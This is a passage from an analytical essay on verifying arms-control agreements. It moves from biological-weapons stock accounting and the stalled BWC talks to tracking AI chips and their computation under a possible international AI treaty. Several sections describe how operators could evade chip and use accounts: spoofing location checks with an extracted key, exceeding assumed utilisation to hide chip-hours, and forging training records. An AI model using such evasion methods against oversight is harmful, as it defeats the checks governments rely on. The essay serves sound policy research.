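Even smallpox stocks have been miscounted, although the disease no longer occurs in nature and international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the virus. On 1 July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, found a box of old vials, six of which contained smallpox virus. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, grew live virus from two of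 them, so the virus had survived about 60 years in storage. The official inventory had been wrong for decades, though nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

Inventories are still useful, since without the 2009 search the unlisted vials would have stayed unlisted. But the Fort Detrick and Bethesda cases suggest that an international inspector, with less access and less time than a laboratory's own staff, could not certify a country's total.

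In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the US National Research Council recommended that regulators not require laboratories to count vials or otherwise measure quantities of select agents, except when moving them between sites. Because the agents replicate, the council considered such counts unreliable and likely to create a false sense of security. It wanted each laboratory to record which agents it holds, where they are, who has access to them and what they are for.

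Inspectors can check a register of this kind without calculating a material balance. They can ask why an unlisted organism is in the freezer, or why someone with no part in a project has a key. However, the register cannot show how much material is missing.

### Declarations, visits and judgements of purpose

A treaty could use the same approach between states. Governments would declare the sites that work with dangerous organisms or could produce them in bulk, and inspectors would visit to check whether the work matched the declaration. At a vaccine plant, they might compare the size of the tanks with the number of doses sold, read the production records and interview the staff separately. Tucker thought assessing intent was as important as gathering physical evidence. He also wanted inspectors to take samples, but to corroborate the results with interviews, visual inspection and audits,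 because a test can give a false positive or miss an organism nobody thought to look for.

Deciding which sites to declare is difficult because breweries and antibiotic factories also use fermentation tanks, and a list of every such site would overwhelm a small inspectorate. Tucker therefore proposed combining several criteria to pick out high-risk facilities. He thought governments should declare every high-containment laboratory working with dangerous pathogens, especially those under military control. He wanted challenge inspections to come with no more than 24 hours' notice, to leave less time to remove traces.

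The George H. W. Bush administration opposed a formal verification protocol in 1991. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it objected that lawful and unlawful production look alike, that inspectors would miss hidden facilities and so create false confidence, and that multinational teams could steal commercial and government secrets.

Supporters of inspections conceded that no negotiated system could find secret facilities with high confidence, but argued that it didn't have to. If known sites were open to inspection, a cheat would have to build a hidden one, which would cost more. And when an intelligence agency found a suspicious building, there would be a legal way to get inspectors inside without revealing how the agency knew about it.

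The two sides used "verification" differently. The US government meant a high probability of detecting a violation through the agreed procedures, while supporters meant the combined effect of many sources, including some outside the treaty. Inspections that catch one cheat in ten fail by the American definition, but they may be worthwhile by the other if a one-in-ten risk of being caught deters some governments.

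A secret programme with a 10% chance of exposure each year has about a 65% chance of exposure within ten years, if each year's chance is independent. But the years are probably not independent, because whatever hid a building from inspectors last year is likely to hide it this year too. Accumulating risk also helps inspectors only against a programme that lasts. A state that kept a seed stock and waited for a crisis before producing anything might risk exposure for only a few weeks.

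For these reasons, inspections of purpose are better at deterring a large standing programme, with permanent staff and test grounds, than at ruling out a small one. The Soviet programme was large, and defectors rather than inspectors revealed it. That doesn't prove inspectors would have missed it, since the treaty gave them no right to look. BWC members adopted a much weaker system. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on relevant sites and activities, but the exchange was not legally binding, and by 1993 fewer than half of them had ever taken part.

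### The failed protocol of 2001

The first Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons and to the lack of any means of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In 1991, BWC members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification methods. The group examined 21, including inspections, continuous monitoring, satellite surveillance and the study of scientific publications. It assessed how well each could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect commercial secrets. In September 1993, the group reported that combinations of the measures would strengthen the treaty, though some measures had technical shortcomings.

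States then held 24 negotiating sessions on a legally binding protocol between 1995 and 2001. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part, recount that the last version of the negotiating text contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. In 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. Several states criticised it, the United States rejected it in the middle of that year, and the talks then collapsed.

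Officially, the United States objected that the protocol would be ineffective. It also wanted to protect information about its biodefence work, and the US pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries feared the theft of commercial secrets. Other major powers shared some of these concerns, though many governments criticised the United States in public.

The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the CWC. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, attributes this partly to "historical guilt" about the industry's involvement in chemical weapons, a guilt the pharmaceutical industry did not share. If he is right, the two treaties differ partly for historical reasons. The fact that organisms regrow explains why the BWC could not have had the CWC's material accounts, but not why it has no inspectors at all.

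Some governments still want to resume the negotiations where they stopped. Writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Revill and colleagues doubt that this would help, because they think it far from clear that the 2001 compromise would have improved confidence in compliance much at the time, let alone now. Great-power rivalry has since made arms control harder, and biology has changed. Factories that use disposable tanks can switch quickly between products, so what an inspector sees during a visit is a weaker guide to what the site made last month. Automated laboratories now run experiments for customers who never enter the building.

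They also quote the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos, who wrote that "biology defies material accountancy-type verification methodologies". None of them concludes that verification is hopeless. Some of the tools VEREX considered have improved a lot. In the early 1990s, commercial satellite images could not show details smaller than about five to ten metres. There are now hundreds of commercial satellites from many countries. Online databases make it far easier to follow scientific publications, patents and trade, and genetic analysis may help trace where an organism came from.

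The UNIDIR paper proposes replacing the old protocol with a new expert review of verification methods, clearer procedures for raising and investigating suspicions, and more staff for the treaty's small support unit. The procedures seem the most important, because better satellite images are of little use if governments have not agreed what happens after one shows something suspicious.

### The negotiations in 2026

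BWC members put verification back on the agenda in December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. It decides by consensus, so any member can block the result.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman circulated that October, recommended a second working group to develop compliance and verification measures and report to the treaty's review conference after next. That group would consider compulsory declarations, checks on and off site, rapid investigations of alleged breaches, and possibly a new organisation to run them. The draft asked for measures that take into account "the unique nature of biological weapons", and it proposed neither quantity limits nor material accounting. It would have increased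 the support unit's staff from four to seven but would not have created an inspectorate.

Members were still arguing over later versions in August 2026. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of daily reports by independent observer Richard Guthrie, reports that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures on verification. India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to all members. By the last day, a smaller Dutch-led group had settled almost all the disputed points on what the verification talks should cover, partly by borrowing wording from the treaty's ban.

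According to Guthrie, the hardest subject was probably trade restrictions, not verification, because some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters want to keep the final decision. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also describes export controls as deeply contested.

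By the end of the August session, delegations had accepted 93.5% of the text, either formally or in private consultations. The talks may be further from success than this figure makes them look, because the remaining text contains the disputes that nobody could settle, and all the agreement is provisional until members adopt the whole report. On the session's first day, several delegations objected in public to passages they had already accepted in private, and the chairman sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

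The group has one more session, in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. It is due to report to the review conference in 2027. Under the 2025 draft's timetable, the second group would report to the following review conference, which Guthrie expects in 2032. In August the chairman suggested finding ways to put some decisions into effect in 2027 instead.

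Guthrie himself would like a legally enforceable agreement with effective verification. After the 2022 conference, CBW Events asked whether either of the 2001 texts was worth returning to. Four years later, the working group is negotiating whether a future group may even discuss binding measures.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether to move the work to another forum, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations after a suspected attack, but it does not prohibit keeping a seed stock or growing more from it.

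## Are AI accelerators like precursors?

Unlike seed stocks, accelerators cannot regrow, and a thousand chips remain a thousand until their owner buys or makes more. In outline, the case for treating them like chemical precursors is:

1. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.
2. Few companies can design or make these chips.
3. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so inspectors can identify it individually.
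4. Most countries import their chips, and customs officers record what crosses the border.
5. So inspectors who follow chips from the factory can work out who is able to train such models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, has published two detailed versions of this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls verification practical because of the first premise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow, while hidden buildings may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across many sites, so several small data centres could replace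 a large one.

### The five conditions

Chips easily meet the condition that the material must not multiply, because new ones come only from factories. Those factories keep production records, so an inspector could treat chips as the IAEA treats plutonium from a reactor.

A known ratio between input and output is the hardest condition for AI accelerators to meet, because the number of chips a company owns does not determine how many models it can train.

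Most AI chips come from a few designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks the industry, covers just five: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. The chips then pass through many more companies, including server assemblers, distributors and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Most of the known smuggling has happened at this stage.

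How the counting error compares with the significant quantity depends on the area being counted. An inspector can count the chips in one building without error. But Epoch AI's worldwide total was recently wrong by about a million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024), and a thousand could support a serious project.

The last condition, a reliable opening inventory, is the furthest from being met. Companies sold millions of chips before anyone proposed an international register, and no inspector has checked where they are.

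### A chip survives the training run

An AI chip is more like production equipment than a precursor. Making nerve agent uses up precursor, but a data centre that trains a model still has all its chips afterwards and can start another run the next day. Chips are therefore closer to the fermenters in which vaccine plants grow microbes, or to the centrifuges that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for bombs.

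The difference shows up in the arithmetic. For a precursor, the ceiling on output depends only on the amount of material. For chips, it also depends on time:

most computation possible = number of chips × operations per second × share of full speed achieved × seconds

An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which is about a quarter of what they estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. If the chips achieve half their rated speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes one H100 about 32 years. More chips shorten the wait:

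| Number of H100s | Time for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 315 |

Real systems lose some efficiency as they grow, so the bottom row is optimistic. But the table shows that the argument's first premise relies on an unstated assumption about speed. A developer needs thousands of chips to finish a large run soon, but fewer if it can wait.

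A chip account limits how much computation a country can do in a month, but not in total. It also cannot show what the chips were used for. If a chemical factory diverts ten tonnes of precursor, its accounts will show ten tonnes missing. But if a data centre with 10,000 declared chips spends a weekend training a forbidden model, inspectors will still find all 10,000 on Monday, so the accounts will show nothing missing even though the state has broken the agreement.

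The comparison with precursors works better for chip-hours than for chips. Chips wear out, but only after several years, by which time a thousand H100s could have completed more than a hundred of these runs. Chip-hours are used up immediately, since an hour of H100 time used on one model is no longer available for another. But inspectors cannot count past chip-hours the way they can count a physical stock. They would need a reliable record of what the chips did, which is separate from a count of the chips and has its own difficulties.

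The objection only partly undermines the argument's conclusion. A country with no chips cannot train anything on them, and one with 16 can do far less training than one with 10,000. Counting production equipment also has precedent in arms control. The OPCW inspects ordinary chemical factories because of what their equipment might be able to make.

### The comparison with uranium

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should guard advanced chips much as they guard enriched uranium.

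Nuclear fuel is in some ways a better comparison for AI accelerators than chemical precursors are. Like nuclear fuel, chips have large, lawful civilian uses, so an agreement has to allow big stocks and monitor them for years. Chips are also separate items, like fuel assemblies, so the IAEA's seals and cameras would work about as well on a rack of servers as on a storage pond. A precursor is usually turned into a product within months, so chemical inspectors have less experience inspecting the same object year after year.

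But the uranium analogy for chips has the same main flaw as the precursor analogy, because uranium in one bomb isn't available for another. A state needs as much uranium again for its second bomb, but it can train a second model on the same chips it used for the first.

In nuclear terms, the chip is closer to the centrifuge. Engineers rate a centrifuge by how much separation it can do in a year, just as they rate a chip by its operations per second. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both the number of installed centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out, so they don't have to infer everything from the centrifuges.

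An AI inspector has nothing equivalent to weigh. Besides chip time, a training run uses data and electricity, and it produces a file. Anyone can copy data, and a power meter shows how heavily the chips were used but not what they computed. The centrifuge comparison is the most accurate of the three, but it offers the least support for relying on counting alone.

### A chip account with invented numbers

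If inspectors had followed every chip from the beginning, the account for a country would be:

made + imported − exported − retired = installed

Suppose a country has made 100,000 chips and imported 700,000 since the first one appeared. It has exported 50,000 and scrapped 50,000, so it should have 700,000 installed. Inspectors find 699,000. A weighing error can't account for the gap, so someone has to explain whether the missing 1,000 chips are somewhere else or were never there.

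Suppose the accounting starts only this year, after most of the chips have already been sold. Inspectors estimate from old sales figures that the country began the year with between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. This year it made 50,000, imported 300,000, exported 20,000 and retired 30,000, a net gain of 300,000. It should now have between 600,000 and 800,000. The same count of 699,000 could mean anything from 101,000 chips missing to 99,000 too many, so inspectors could no longer detect the gap of a thousand.

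The inspectors could instead accept the country's own figure for the start of the year. If the country declares 399,000, the account balances even if it has more in a warehouse that it left off the list. Syria's chemical declaration balanced in the same way for years.

As a country's stock of chips grows, a fixed number of hidden chips becomes a smaller share of the total but can still do as much computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the imaginary country's stock also tripled every year, an uncertainty of 100,000 chips would fall from about 14% of the total to less than 2% in two years. Yet 100,000 H100s could still do thousands of the runs in the table each year. The hidden chips become less important only as they fail or as newer ones make them too slow to matter.

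The entry for retired chips also needs physical proof. A company may write off a working chip because newer ones are cheaper to run, so a chip listed as retired may still be usable unless inspectors have seen it destroyed.

### How many chips exist

Worldwide, exports and imports cancel out, so the stock of AI accelerators is the number made minus the number retired. No public register records either figure. Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, public statements, analysts' estimates and news reports, essentially by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia has disclosed the most about its shipments, and Amazon's figures are the least certain.

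To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI, by the H100's. By this measure, a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Using Epoch AI's data, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The total is probably more certain than its parts, since some errors cancel, but it is still much less exact than an inventory. Epoch AI counts chips when the designer delivers them to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. It does not subtract retired chips or include smaller designers. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found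 that an error in how it treated Oracle's chips had inflated its total for chip owners by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled to China.

The choice of unit matters too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that rated 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, grew 4.6 times. An inspectorate would do better to record each chip's model and serial number and convert to a common unit afterwards, so that it could change the conversion without recounting the chips.

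Concentrated ownership would make a real inventory easier. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so truthful declarations from these five companies could cover most of the stock. The other 29% would be nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the total under "Other", a category that excludes the large technology companies, the main AI developers and Chinese customers.

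The stock is also growing quickly. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Shipments of Google's chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Until a register exists, each year's new chips add to the unknown opening inventory.

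### How many chips were smuggled

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so chips that reached China illegally are a test of how well anyone can trace them. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the number of these chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

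Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. One starts from the chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and news investigations alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming investigators had found about a quarter of the total. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

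The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The total was about 700,000.

The estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, a range that alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight. It based its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are not obviously a good guide to how often smuggled servers are detected.

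Earlier estimates look similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number and size of sellers from CNAS.

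The sources at least agree that smuggling grew. CNAS (2023) guessed that the number of accelerators smuggled in 2023 was probably in the hundreds, and at most in the low thousands.

### What the cases show

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. In the largest, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and implies that at least half of the total did. No court had tested these allegations when Epoch AI published.

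The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and comes close to a real accounting of chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imported total.

A gap this size needs an explanation, but it does not prove smuggling. The chips might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China, which would reduce its total for alleged diversion by about two-fifths. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's opaque chain of owners may have ties to China.

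The remaining cases are much smaller. The Hao Global case involved 1,776 H100s, which the plea deal indicates reached China. C4ADS searched public records and found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years. It thinks these figures almost certainly understate the trade. Even so, the gap between them and the modelled totals shows how much the estimate depends on two large cases and an assumption about what investigators missed.

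Trade records provide a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips.

As the OPCW's figures show, trade records often don't match for innocent reasons. The Malaysian gap is more informative than most because it is in the direction smuggling would produce. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them, but the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to.

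All this evidence comes from a trade restriction that China never agreed to. Under a treaty that included China, inspectors could ask to see the Chinese end of each shipment. The smuggling estimates show how badly chip accounting works when only the exporter wants the accounts to balance, and it would be easier under many treaties.

### Registries and location checks

The simplest remedy is a register that lists every chip's serial number, owner and location, with a new entry for each sale. Scher and Thiergart propose that governments establish where the chips are at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then keep watching them. Inspectors with cameras could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, each chip could report its own location, which would avoid the visits but needs more secure hardware.

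A server at a known location can check how far away a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the chip cannot be there.

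A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may just be busy. A chip that stops replying may be broken, unplugged or in another country. Strictly speaking, the reply locates the key rather than the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

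The US Congress has been considering a requirement of this kind since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could satisfy the draft through inspections of their facilities, their own attestations or location signals. These methods provide very different levels of evidence. An attestation is only the company's word, which the employees in the Supermicro case are accused of abusing.

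In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's later conduct supports his account. Around the start of December, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. This shows that Nvidia can track chips for customers who cooperate, but not that the system would withstand a government determined to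 defeat it.

The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to keep it in the final version, but Congress still had to pass the bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

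Even if it works perfectly, the act will not create an international account of chips, because it covers only exports. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and a treaty partner would want to see those chips as well.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A precursor has to be physically present where it is used, but a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts the chips that China can rent as well as those inside its borders. On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had rented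 chips remotely, and a separate bill would let the department regulate remote access directly.

### Chips made in China

A state that makes its own chips, like one that makes its own precursors, keeps them out of trade records. China is the main example. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that after the United States tightened its controls, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

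Export controls therefore make the account harder to verify, because they reduce imports, which outsiders can check, and encourage domestic production. Nvidia has now stopped selling China even the licensed H200, the most advanced chip that Washington allowed. If that continues, outsiders will have to estimate most of China's new capacity from what Huawei announces, what its suppliers deliver and what its data centres look like.

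Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Even a small share of the market can be a large number of chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 in 2024, so concealing 1% of them would leave 2,000 unaccounted for.

Inspectors could also track the inputs used to make chips. These are easier to follow than the inputs to chemicals, which become more common with each step back in the supply chain. Advanced chips require scarce inputs, including specialised memory and manufacturing machines that only a few companies make, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Inspectors could count the machines, check how many silicon wafers they process and estimate how many chips should result. As with a chemical plant, the yield would be uncertain, because some of the chips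 on each wafer are defective.

The machines already in China are another opening inventory that no outsider has verified. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the number is still rising. The Match Act, part of the same defence bill, would press American allies to restrict sales of the equipment and require companies to get US permission to service restricted machines.

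### Gaming cards as unlisted substitutes

A chip account covers only listed chips, just as the chemical schedules cover only listed chemicals. Many other processors can do the same calculations more slowly. The most obvious substitutes are gaming graphics cards, which Nvidia also makes and shops sell to the public. Epoch AI's sales figures cover dedicated AI accelerators, so these cards are not in the 20 million.

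Chinese dealers evidently see a market for gaming cards under US export restrictions. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which draws on a *Financial Times* investigation, describes sellers on Chinese social media openly advertising one such card, the 5090, alongside the H100 and H200. The advertisements do not show how many buyers wanted the 5090 for AI rather than games.

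Gaming cards are poor substitutes for AI accelerators in the largest training runs because they have less memory and slower connections to one another. They matter more when the limit on unmonitored computing power is low. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If a gaming card did a quarter of an H100's work, 65 cards would exceed that limit, and an internet café might own that many.

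Whoever draws up the list can either exclude such cards and accept a gap, or include them and try to register equipment in millions of homes. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to define certain chips as AI chips and leave out the rest, as US export controls already do. They also warn that better methods of distributed training would make small or scattered groups of chips more useful, so a definition that is safe this year may need to change, a problem the OPCW also faced with Novichoks.

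## Counting what the chips are used for

Because training uses up chip-hours rather than chips, an agreement that limits it needs a second set of books. This use account divides up all the computation that the declared chips could have done:

available computation = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unaccounted

The left-hand side is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and the length of the period. The operator reports the training and inference. Idle time is what the chips could have computed while unused. "Unaccounted" is whatever remains, like the material unaccounted for in a nuclear balance. A real account would need another entry for lawful work that isn't AI, such as weather simulation.

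If legitimate uses account for nearly all of the chips' computation, too little remains for a large secret project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in most detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They prefer to track computation because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track. Scher and Thiergart also want operators to keep a registry of chip activity and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

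Inspectors can check some limits without a use account. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of FLOP or as a processing speed. Inspectors can check a cap on a country's total installed speed from the chip account alone, but they need to know what the chips did to check a cap on the FLOP used for one model.

### How much computation fits inside 1%

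Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. That is about 40% of an H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, a slower format than the 8-bit one behind the earlier table of training times. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips can do the following in 90 days:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If inspectors can account for 99% of this computation, the remaining 1% is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the largest training run that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow.

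A country with a million chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If inspectors can't account for 1% of that, the gap is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap is about 13 times this threshold. To shrink it to one training run at the threshold, inspectors would have to account for 99.92% of the country's computation.

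Large nuclear plants have the same difficulty, since 1% of a year's plutonium at Rokkasho is enough for ten bombs. In both cases, the measurement error grows with the size of the operation, but the amount inspectors need to detect stays the same.

An AI inspector has a small advantage if the missing 1% consists of spare seconds scattered across a million chips. That time is hard to use for a training run, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. But the missing 1% could also be 10,000 chips working full time on something else.

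### The operator's records

Cloud companies already keep much of the information that a use account needs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns US export rules, proposes that they calculate each customer's use like this:

computation = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The companies would report the results to the US Commerce Department or to auditors twice a year, with billing records as support. They would probably also have to share information with one another, because a customer could divide its work among several of them.

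This is the most mature part of the use account. Cloud companies usually charge by the chip-hour, so the accounts have a commercial basis, as the first nuclear accounts did at West Valley. Inspectors can count the chips, look up or test their peak speed, and use electricity meters to check how long they were active.

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip actually achieves, is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. One of their solutions is to assume that the operator did its declared work efficiently:

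chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The 100,000 chips in the example provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose an honest operator spends all of them on one declared run and achieves 40% utilisation. If the inspectors believe that a good team would reach 50%, they will credit the run with only 173 million chip-hours, and the operator will have to account for the other 43 million even though it did not misuse them.

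The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the inspectors assume 40% utilisation but the operator has quietly reached 50%, the operator can finish the declared run with 43 million chip-hours to spare. That is enough for another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the account still balances. Either way, a disagreement of ten percentage points about utilisation changes the use of a fifth of the chip-hours, so a 1% gap seems optimistic.

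Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival.

### Re-running samples of declared work

An operator could also hide chip time by exaggerating how much work it did, so inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened. They can check training by repeating small parts of it. Developers save the weights at intervals during a run. The inspectors pick an interval at random, load the weights saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get the weights saved at its end.

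They need surprisingly few samples. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. That chance is the same for a small data centre and a huge one. But if every record covers an equal amount of work, 0.1% of the million-chip country's annual computation is still 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of detecting misreporting of 0.01%.

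Honest re-runs don't always match exactly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues think inference can be repeated exactly if both sides use whole-number arithmetic and fix every random choice. How reliably re-runs can check training is less settled. In some experiments, the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but researchers have done few tests against forged records. One of the best defences is to make the developer use its data in a random order that the inspectors can check. This doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, which is common in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for successful attempts.

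The re-runs also need computers that both sides trust, since the developer has to load its weights and code onto them. Baker and colleagues describe a facility where the inspectors supply and secure the machines while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues include such a facility in one of their schemes, along with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

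### What power readings can show

Re-running declared work cannot reveal a job that the operator never declared. To find such a job, inspectors need a measurement that doesn't depend on the operator's software. Electric power is the obvious candidate because every calculation uses some.

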